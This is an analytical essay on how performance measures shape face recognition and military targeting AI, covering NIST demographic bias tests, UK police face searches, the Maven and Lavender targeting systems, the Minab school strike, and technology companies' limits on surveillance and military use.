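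Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved Black people. The force called the imbalance statistically insignificant, citing the small sample. If half the people scanned had been Black and everyone faced the same risk of error, the probability of eight or more of the ten being Black would be about 5%. It would be lower if fewer than half had been Black. Ten cases are too few to establish whether error rates differ by race, but they give little reassurance, and much larger tests have found differences of this kind.

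### Differences between groups

A fixed overall false match rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose 90% of comparisons involve one group, whose false match rate is 0.5 per 100,000, and the rest involve a second group, whose rate is 5.5 per 100,000. The overall rate is 1 per 100,000, but people in the second group face 11 times the risk of a false match. If a developer is judged on how many true matches its system misses at that overall rate, closing the gap between groups does not directly improve its score.

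In 2019 Grother and colleagues reported that accuracy differed between demographic groups in most of the algorithms they tested. False positive rates often differed by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by less than a factor of 3. On high-quality application photos, false positives were most common for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for Eastern Europeans. On US mugshots, false positive rates were highest for American Indians. Women generally had two to five times as many false positives as men, and rates were also higher for children and the elderly.

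The pattern was different for missed matches, or false negatives. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest false negative rates, although Grother and colleagues thought differences in the time between photographs might explain this. Someone who looked only at these errors could have concluded that the algorithms worked especially well for Black suspects.

Several algorithms from China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, in some cases lower than for white faces. This suggests that training images affect the differences in false positive rates between groups, and that developers can reduce these differences by collecting other images. Grother and colleagues did not test the cause, because they ran each algorithm as its developer had submitted it.

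The results also gave developers little reason to think the gaps were necessary for accuracy. Some one-to-many algorithms, including one from Idemia and one from the Japanese company NEC, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The NEC algorithm was also, on many measures, the most accurate that NIST had evaluated.

NIST had been giving developers of one-to-one algorithms demographic results since 2017, hoping they would fix the differences between groups. In 2019 it announced that it would report accuracy in a way that pushed developers towards similar false positive rates for everyone. Its tables now give each algorithm's highest and lowest false match rates across groups and the ratio between them. They still list the overall false non-match rate first, so that readers can start with the more accurate algorithms.

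A few large companies stopped selling face recognition to the police in 2020, but others began to compete on the new figures. Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* describes how Rank One (later ROC) advertised that year that it came 12th when vendors were judged by their worst-performing group. In 2022 Idemia claimed near-identical false match rates across groups and said its algorithm was more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*. Idemia's 2026 announcement lists fairness in false positives alongside its first-place rankings for accuracy.

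Publishing the results clearly gave vendors a new selling point. The effect on the algorithms is harder to isolate, because Idemia had removed the detectable gap from its one-to-many algorithm before the 2019 results came out.

Gaps between demographic groups remain. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives examples in which the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for Eastern European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. In another example, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women.

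NIST notes that the composition of the gallery affects these ratios. The gallery contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches pair women from the same region, and they grow in proportion to the number of women from that region in the gallery, dividing the ratios by relative group size roughly corrects them. The ratio for East Asian women then falls from 200 to about 60, and the ratio for West African women rises from 19 to about 50. The corrected ratios are much closer together than the published ones, but both are still very large. A police force with a different gallery would see different figures.

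NIST's accuracy tests offer the best support for the view that a buyer's measure can improve a product. Idemia reported that its 2026 entry made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry in matching visa and border photos. This is the company's own account, but NIST did the scoring. A border agency that buys such an algorithm will use it for nearly the same task and kind of photo, so the test closely matches what the agency needs. Fewer missed matches at a fixed false match rate is a real improvement for that agency, even if the vendor's motive is commercial. The benefit is less certain for a buyer with worse photos or a different definition of success.

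### Police searches in the UK

British police use face recognition to compare a picture of a suspect with more than 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's counterpart to NIST, tested the algorithm, which came from the German company Cognitec. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that, at the police's operational setting, the algorithm returned the right person in over 99% of searches where that person was in the gallery. The laboratory also found significant differences between groups, and at some settings false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women.

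Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024, when the laboratory reported it in an earlier review. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". The council reversed its decision the following month.

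The police wanted more leads, and the council satisfied them by changing the match threshold, without retraining the algorithm. This resembles the watchlist example, except that here the buyers preferred the measure that ignored false matches. They may have had a good reason, since a stricter threshold probably lost some correct matches too. The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many, because those figures count every search that returned a possible match, right or wrong. Counting leads this way makes a search that returns only strangers look more successful than one that correctly returns nobody.

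The Home Office defends the system by saying that trained officers review every result before acting. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, although nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. A year later, the police inspectorate found that the human check was unreliable. Some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Officers had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, which made reliable matches less likely. Tests on NIST's portraits of visa applicants give little idea of how an algorithm will perform on such images.

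Outside supervision had not corrected the problem either. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only in late November 2025, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias and would begin testing it in early 2026. According to the campaign group Big Brother Watch, the inspectorate found in November 2026 that police were still using an algorithm they knew was more likely to misidentify people from ethnic minorities.

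## Speed and target counts in military targeting systems

British police chiefs went back to a lower face recognition threshold because their forces wanted more leads. Armed forces also judge targeting software largely by how much it produces. They publicise the number of targets, the time from detecting something to deciding whether to attack it, and the staff saved. All three figures can improve even as more of the targets are wrong.

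The best-documented example is the US military's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence on one map and helps officers choose what to attack. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video that analysts had no time to watch. Google left the project in 2018, and Palantir, a data analysis company, became the main contractor.

### From sensor data to a strike

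The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the steps from collecting data to striking a target in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* The system takes in data from satellites, drones, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024. Computer vision models search the images and put a yellow box around each possible target, and analysts check the labels. When an officer selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and other weapons that could strike it. The officer compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, gives the order on the same screen, and watches the results through the sensors.

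More people, including imagery specialists and lawyers, normally review targets planned in advance. The Pentagon has a directive on autonomy in weapons, and Defense One (2026) reported that Pentagon policy still requires humans to select every target.

Some of these steps are much easier to score than others. Developers can test detection by comparing a model's labels with those of people who have studied the same images. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, reported that Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and current models may do much better. For the later steps, the software can simply record how long each one takes.

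Human approval is harder to score, because a reviewer who approves every target quickly may be working from an excellent list or may not be checking it. Somebody would have to investigate a sample of the approved targets again to find out, which takes time that the software was meant to save.

### What the army rewarded

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven. The researchers interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and watched one of the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers in these exercises practise the whole process, from finding possible targets and filtering out unlawful ones to firing live rounds at practice targets.

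The corps commander, General Michael Kurilla, judged the project by "the efficiency of targeting" rather than by whether the developers had finished planned parts of the software. The developers worked in 90-day cycles, timed so that each version was used in an exercise. Sometimes the army gave several companies the same task to compare their approaches, and a contractor brought companies in or dropped them as needs changed.

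The project was a great success by Kurilla's measure. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that soldiers could relay a target in under a minute. Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 good decisions an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Because the goal counts decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to strike one, a careful team could in principle meet it by rejecting most of the targets it saw.

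The soldiers cared about accuracy. They noticed when changing weather made one algorithm worse and worked with its developers to improve it. They also switched off algorithms that had become less accurate, and the programme paid a separate company for continuous testing. Soldiers on a practice range can see that a detector has missed a vehicle, but they won't discover that the target database lists a school as a barracks unless somebody has put such a school into the exercise.

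Probasco documents an influence only on which software remained after each cycle and which parts of the work the developers tried to speed up. This does not establish that anyone trained a model to propose as many targets as possible.

### Maven in 2026

Kurilla later led Centcom and brought elements of Maven with him, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. By March 2026 every US regional command had the system. That month Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, which gives it a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that the ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in May 2025. For 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven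 and a related system.

Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). Many of these users do not choose targets. The Marines, for example, now file routine situation reports through Maven (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

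In March 2026 Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who led the agency responsible for Maven's image analysis, said the system could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. The army's goal was 1,000 decisions, so this figure does not show that the army reached it. With more computers, the software could produce ten times as many recommendations, but reviewing them with the same care would take ten times as many hours of human work.

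### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known accounts of how this pace affects human review come from Gaza and describe Israeli systems from 2023 and earlier. The Israeli military used one, the Gospel, to propose buildings and other structures as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the military, said in 2023 that it had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting in 2021, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

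In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on another system, Lavender, in +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to an armed group, and that it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspects. The military checked a sample of several hundred, found that about 90% had been identified correctly, and approved the system for wide use. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours.

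If the sample was representative, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake, although the military did not attack everyone on it. The number of suspects also depended on the score the military required to treat someone as a suspect. One of Abraham's sources recalled that superiors demanded more targets, and that the military attacked at a lower threshold on days when there were too few.

The Israeli military denied the central claim. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, said it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The dispute is partly about what to call the software, but the denial also contradicts the officers on how much checking took place. Outsiders cannot test the 10% figure, but some later coverage presents it as fact. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained*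 does so and calls it a false positive rate. That term is wrong because the military sampled people Lavender had already marked, whereas a false positive rate would measure the share of Gaza's civilians it marked.

Later reporting has established more about the rules for attacks than about the software. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order, issued within hours of Hamas's attack on October 7, 2023, that let officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed and said it had followed the law. The limit on civilian deaths worked as a second threshold, because raising it made more of the proposed targets eligible for attack, regardless of how accurate Lavender was.

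### AI in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and US officials have confirmed that they used AI in choosing targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of Centcom, said in March that AI tools were reducing work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Defence officials told Military Times that they had used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The White House maintained that all were legitimate, while journalists documented damage to civilian buildings.

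It is less clear how much of this the software made possible. CSIS calls the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets a tenfold increase on what the military could do before Maven. Palantir's technology chief claimed more than twice as many strikes a day with far fewer analysts, according to International Business Times' *Palantir's AI Powers US Strikes in Iran War*. These are different comparisons, and the second comes from Maven's seller. The Decoder cites reports that Anthropic's model Claude, which worked inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But "suggested" could mean that AI found sites in new images, or that it picked out and ranked sites already in a military database. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026).

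One target struck on the first day had been in the database for years. Two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, describes the error based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation. Satellite images from 2017 and 2018 showed a football pitch and walls separating the school from the base. An analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed a military facility. Planners fed that entry into Maven, which returned it as a recommended target.

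Early accounts blamed people. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and sources said much the same in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In the later investigation, however, officials said that some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had failed. People familiar with the contracts agreed that the government was mainly responsible for the quality of the data. The software may therefore have worked exactly as the contract required, while its users expected it to make a check that the contract did not include.

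There was also very little time to check targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took minutes. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams by about 90%, and Centcom's team went from ten people to one. If the team had been given 24 hours to check the first day's 1,000 targets, ten people working without a break would have had about 14 minutes for each target, and one person less than a minute and a half. No member of the team reviewed the school. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have caught the mistake.

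Haste is easier to defend when a force is responding to an attack. Laurie Blank, a former Pentagon lawyer, said in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* that rushing to hit targets planned in advance "just isn't the same thing".

### Why civilian harm is hard to count

Commanders know by the end of the day how many targets they struck, but they may never know how many civilians they killed. In Somalia, US Africa Command has confirmed six civilian deaths over years of operations, while the monitoring group Airwars estimates up to 170, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* ("What happened in Jamaame?"), which cites the Guardian. Because counts can differ this much, civilian deaths would be a poor basis for awarding bonuses or renewing contracts.

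Part of the gap comes from the standard of proof. Africa Command confirmed that it carried out strikes near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025, but decided that reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths did not meet its standard, which requires harm to be more likely than not. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* adds that a UN-led network recorded 12 deaths in the area over the following days, but could not separate deaths caused by air strikes from those caused by ground fighting. Even at Minab, which journalists and UN investigators have studied closely, published death tolls range from just over 150 to at least 175.

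Holmstrom and Milgrom's building contractor neglects whatever the owner cannot measure, and a targeting team can neglect care in favor of speed for the same reason. The team can lengthen its target list immediately by accepting weaker evidence. The harm from a wrong target may not come to light until months later, if at all, and by then another office is responsible for dealing with it. Cutting the civilian protection teams made this imbalance worse because it removed people who might have noticed the harm.

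Pressure to lower the threshold for accepting targets should be greatest when good targets run out. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list in Iran was "mostly exhausted" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). There is no public evidence that Centcom then accepted weaker targets, as Abraham's source said the Israeli military did, but a commander whose success depends on the number of strikes has a reason to accept them.

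A high count may not serve the military's own aims either. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that the systems exist mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Fewer targets might not have improved the outcome, but 13,000 strikes had not produced the victory that the count was supposed to indicate.

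Reviewers are also subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. Klare quotes a researcher's warning that approval could become "a mere formality". This bias is more likely when people have little time and the suggestions are usually right, so a more accurate system can make its remaining errors harder to catch.

### Whether better information reduces mistakes

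Supporters of Maven argue that the old process was dangerous too. Probasco describes staff moving information by hand, with a chance of error at every step. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first led Project Maven, estimated that people used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software collects the data, analysts can spend longer on each target. The Minab case partly supports this argument, because a system that connected the 2019 note to the targeting database might have saved the school.

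Palantir has since added a tool to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. This is the most direct evidence that such software can prevent mistakes, although it comes from one unnamed source and includes no figures. Palantir added the check within seven months of the strike, which suggests that it was missing earlier because nobody had made it a priority. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm, "so they don't get them". That may be changing, as Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection as preparation for a divided Washington.

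CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. It bases this conclusion on the system's design, which lets people check the AI's labels, and does not compare error rates. Whether people have time to make those checks depends on how many targets their commanders want.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, found no evidence that early versions of Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, and reports that harm increased after their introduction. The increase could have had other causes, particularly as the military keeps secret which strikes Maven assisted. Shabibi also describes a 2019 raid in Syria in which Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm workers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim.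 If he was right, the fatal mistake was about who was in the vehicle, and an accuracy score for detecting vehicles would still have counted the detection as a success.

A lower error rate can still lead to more mistakes in total if the number of strikes rises. A force that attacks 100 targets a day and gets 4% of them wrong makes four mistakes a day. If software halves the error rate but allows 1,000 attacks a day, the force makes 20. If the list of targets were fixed, the same software would halve the number of mistakes, however quickly the force worked through the list. The argument for Maven therefore depends on whether commanders use the time it saves to check targets or to attack more of them.

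Comparing strikes planned with and without AI could at least show whether the error rate falls. But the US military may not record whether it used AI in a particular strike, according to Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’*. Without those records, even the Pentagon would struggle to make the comparison.

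## Sellers' own limits on surveillance and military use

Larry Lewis complained that militaries rarely ask for features in targeting software that protect civilians. A seller can set limits without waiting for a request, by refusing some kinds of work or by forbidding some uses in its usage policy, the written rules on what customers may do with its system. Several large technology companies have published limits like these, and customers have since wanted more than most of those limits allowed.

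### Google's weapons pledge

Google adopted its limits after employees objected to its work for the Pentagon on Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the following month. Google then confirmed that it would not renew the contract. Days later, it published a set of AI principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

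In the principles, Google promised not to design or deploy AI for weapons or other technologies mainly intended to injure people or directly help injure them. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", technologies likely to cause overall harm, and technologies whose purpose went against international law and human rights. It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

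These rules might have allowed Maven. Software that labels vehicles in drone video doesn't injure anyone by itself, and whether it "directly" helps to injure people depends on how many steps separate labeling a vehicle from bombing it. Google had already decided to leave the project, so it never had to apply the wording to Maven.

In February 2025 Google replaced its 2018 principles with three general aims: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. Fortune (2025) noted that the wording on weapons and surveillance had been removed. Google's *Responsible AI*, which announced the change, still commits the company to following widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assessing whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh" its risks. The 2018 principles included almost the same test but ruled out weapons and abusive surveillance however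 large the expected benefit, whereas Google can now weigh the benefits of those too.

Google said it made the change because AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people used, and because governments and standards bodies had since published frameworks that companies could follow. It also thought democracies should win the global competition for leadership in AI, and it wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that "supports national security". EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from an American privacy group, called the change a broken promise.

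Five months later, Google was one of the four companies that signed prototype deals with the Pentagon. The timing fits the suspicion that Google wanted the work, though it may also have believed its stated reasons. Because the 2018 principles covered what Google itself designed, removing them allowed its engineers to build and train systems that the company had ruled out. That doesn't mean they did so, and Google announced no such system with the change.

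### OpenAI's deleted military ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy forbade activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then removed the words "military and warfare" but kept a rule against harming people and against developing or using weapons. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) revealed the deletion, which OpenAI had not announced.

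OpenAI said it had rewritten the whole page to make it clearer, and that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was easy to understand and apply widely. It also had a customer in mind, the Pentagon agency DARPA, with which it was working on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure relies on. In a statement published by the business site Verdict, OpenAI said it had not been clear whether the old ban on military use allowed such work.

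Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer who had written about these risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy put legality ahead of safety, since much of what armies do is lawful. Lucy Suchman, one of the researchers behind the study of Pentagon funding calls, pointed to the change from "military" to "weapons", which left OpenAI free to support the systems around a weapon, such as command and control, as long as nobody counted them as part of the weapon.

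The old ban may have had little effect in practice. In 2023 OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and US military personnel already seemed to be using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork.

The deletion also doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models differently. A usage policy sets out what customers may do, whereas refusals come from post-training and from the filters and monitoring around the model. An army clerk who asked ChatGPT to tidy up a purchase order would probably have got an answer under either policy, because the request contains nothing a model could recognise as warfare. A question about aiming artillery might have been refused under both.

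OpenAI could hardly discuss a custom model with an army while its own rules excluded armies as customers. Deleting that exclusion left the company free to negotiate. This made later changes to training possible, though the deletion did not itself change training.

### Face recognition for the police

Amazon's limit concerns Rekognition, its service for analysing images and video, which can compare faces. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union found that Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon disputed the test, but civil rights groups and some of its investors urged it to stop selling face recognition to the police, according to Fortune (2020).

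On June 10, 2020, during the outcry over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition service. IBM had said two days earlier that it would leave the face recognition business. Amazon hoped the moratorium would give Congress time to pass rules. Organisations looking for trafficking victims and missing children could still use the service. Microsoft said shortly afterwards that it would not sell face recognition to the police until there was federal regulation, as The Express Tribune reported.

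The year passed without a federal law. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely, and its terms of May 2026 still include it.

Amazon's moratorium is narrower than the pause on "police use" it announced. The ban in its terms covers only police departments' use of face comparison in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* reports that the words about criminal investigations first appear in an archived copy of the terms from June 26, 2020, 16 days after the announcement.

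The difference mattered in January 2024, when a Justice Department inventory revealed that the FBI was using Rekognition in a project called Tyr. The FBI planned to adapt the software to find nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information" in images and videos. Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI's access to the face functions. Amazon did not answer either question directly, but said that Rekognition had many uses unrelated to faces and that nothing in the inventory showed a breach. The FBI declined to comment.

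AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sets separate rules for law enforcement agencies that use face comparison in criminal investigations. For example, a trained person must independently examine the evidence before acting on a match, and an agency needs a warrant or similar authorisation to keep a specific person under sustained surveillance, except in emergencies. Amazon evidently does not regard every such agency as a police department. A former employee, Charles Forrest, alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon had sold Rekognition to UK law enforcement despite the moratorium. Amazon maintained that it had kept its promise, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*.

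The terms also affect the data available for development. Amazon may use the images that customers process with Rekognition to improve the service unless the customer opts out, but it may not reuse the lists of numbers that represent individual faces. A ban on police searches therefore keeps the images from those searches away from Amazon's developers, making it one of the few limits that could plausibly affect training. It is unknown whether the ban has changed Amazon's models.

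Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to police forces, appointed an outside ethics board. In 2019 the board advised against face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was not reliable enough, and Axon agreed not to sell it for the time being. In 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones carrying Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, nevertheless announced that the company would develop such drones to stop gunmen in schools. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

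Axon's limit on face recognition lasted about six years. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras that compared faces with a watchlist of roughly 7,000 people. Smith described the test as early field research into how well the technology worked and what safeguards it needed. A field trial can show whether the technology is reliable, which the board had questioned. It also gives Axon's engineers a police customer's results to improve on, whether or not they train anything on the footage.

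### Microsoft and the recorded phone calls

Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, after employees and members of the public raised concerns, Microsoft (2025) announced the results of an internal review and of fact-finding by an outside firm. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, read internal documents, and found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms or that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to harm people in Gaza.

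Less than three months later the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, which carries a later Guardian report, describes an archive of up to 8,000 terabytes in the Netherlands. The unit's staff described their ambition as "A million calls an hour", and the archive let intelligence officers play back and analyse the calls of an entire population.

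Microsoft ordered a second review, and on September 25 its president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services. Smith explained in the memo, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), that the reviewers had examined the company's own accounts, documents and messages but had not opened any of the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. The company's records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain itself.

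A cloud company can tell from its billing records how many terabytes a customer stores, but not whether the data is phone calls or payroll records. It knows even less about software that runs on a customer's own machines, and Microsoft had acknowledged in May that its reviews could not cover such use. The first review may therefore have been honest and still have missed the archive.

But some of Microsoft's staff were much closer to the project than its auditors were. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that a team of Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in Unit 8200, worked directly with the unit after its commander met Microsoft's chief executive in 2021. The head of Microsoft Israel left in 2026 after an investigation. According to Israeli press reports summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict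 zones* (2026), it examined whether the subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters. Customer privacy explains why Microsoft did not read the files, but not why the people who enforced its terms didn't learn what the engineers knew about the project.

Shareholders have also objected, in a proposal published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic social justice group, that a newspaper found the misuse when Microsoft's own human rights checks had not. Microsoft's remedies suggest that it partly agrees. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company promises stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and a closer look at how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. It has also set up a way for staff to report concerns anonymously.

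The withdrawal barely affected the surveillance. The unit seems to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, about seven weeks before Microsoft cut the unit off. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the archive to Amazon's cloud. Israeli officials told local media that they had backed up the data and that the military had lost no operational capability. Microsoft still supplies the defence ministry with cloud and AI services, including translation. It enforced its limit on its own servers, and nothing it has published suggests that it retrained a model.

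### Why some limits lasted longer

| Limit | What the seller had to know to apply it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Google: no AI for weapons or abusive surveillance | What its own engineers were building | Google removed it in 2025 |
| OpenAI: no "military and warfare" use | Who its users were and what they were doing | OpenAI deleted it in 2024 |
| Amazon: no police face comparison in criminal investigations | Which customers were police departments, and the purpose of their searches | Still in force in May 2026 |
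| Axon: no face recognition on body cameras | What its own engineers were building | Axon began a police trial in 2025 |
| Microsoft: no mass surveillance of civilians | What was in a customer's files | Microsoft enforced it against one unit in 2025 |

The table gives little evidence that limits last longer when the seller can easily see whether anyone is breaking them. Google and Axon knew exactly what they were building, yet both changed their limits, while Microsoft had the least visibility and kept its rule. Visibility affects whether a seller can enforce a limit, but it doesn't stop the seller from rewriting a limit it no longer wants.

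How much a company depends on the customer seems to explain more. Axon depends on police forces, so giving up a product they might want would be expensive. Amazon sells to almost everyone and can do without selling face searches to police. Microsoft stopped some services to one unit but kept the ministry as a customer. Google's pledge and OpenAI's ban, by contrast, kept them out of much of the Pentagon's large AI budget. Narrow limits give up less revenue, which may be why the limits that survived are narrow. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations, and the companies have disclosed little about what each customer was worth to them.

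Public pressure was better at producing limits than at preserving them. Staff protests preceded Google's principles, and campaigners and investors had pressed Amazon for two years before it acted. Protests at Microsoft's headquarters and by a group of its own workers had not been enough to make it act in May 2025. That changed by September because journalists had supplied details its lawyers could check, such as the location of the archive. No single embarrassing fact could put similar pressure on Google over its principles, and it dropped them in a blog post about several other policies.

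Rivals' behaviour can encourage a company to adopt limits or to drop them. Amazon paused police sales in the same week as IBM, and Microsoft soon followed, so Amazon had less reason to fear losing customers to its largest competitors. Google dropped its pledge more than a year after OpenAI removed its military ban. In 2026, Anthropic refused to give up its contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It then lost most of its classified work, while OpenAI and Google signed classified agreements of their own.

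### The case for staying

The companies have a serious argument for working with security agencies. Democratic countries need capable tools to defend themselves, and their armed forces won't get the best ones if the leading developers refuse to work with them. Some of the work is also hard to object to, such as OpenAI's DARPA project, which would protect software that hospitals and power companies may depend on. A ban on all military work suited that project poorly. This second argument is weaker for Google, because its 2018 principles already allowed cybersecurity work for the armed forces. To justify the 2025 change, Google needed a reason to reconsider its limits on weapons and surveillance, and competition between countries is the only reason it gave that comes close to justifying that.

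Withdrawal can also do harm. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, warns that a company holding a security agency's data must be extremely careful about cutting off access, and should not end programmes that are lawful and justified. If sellers often cut off access, agencies may stop relying on private companies, particularly foreign ones. Berger still sees sellers as an important check on surveillance, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to the security services. But it is hard to decide where a seller should stop. Berger asks whether Microsoft, if it objects to the surveillance itself and not just to hosting it, should also worry about the agency's use of Word and Excel.

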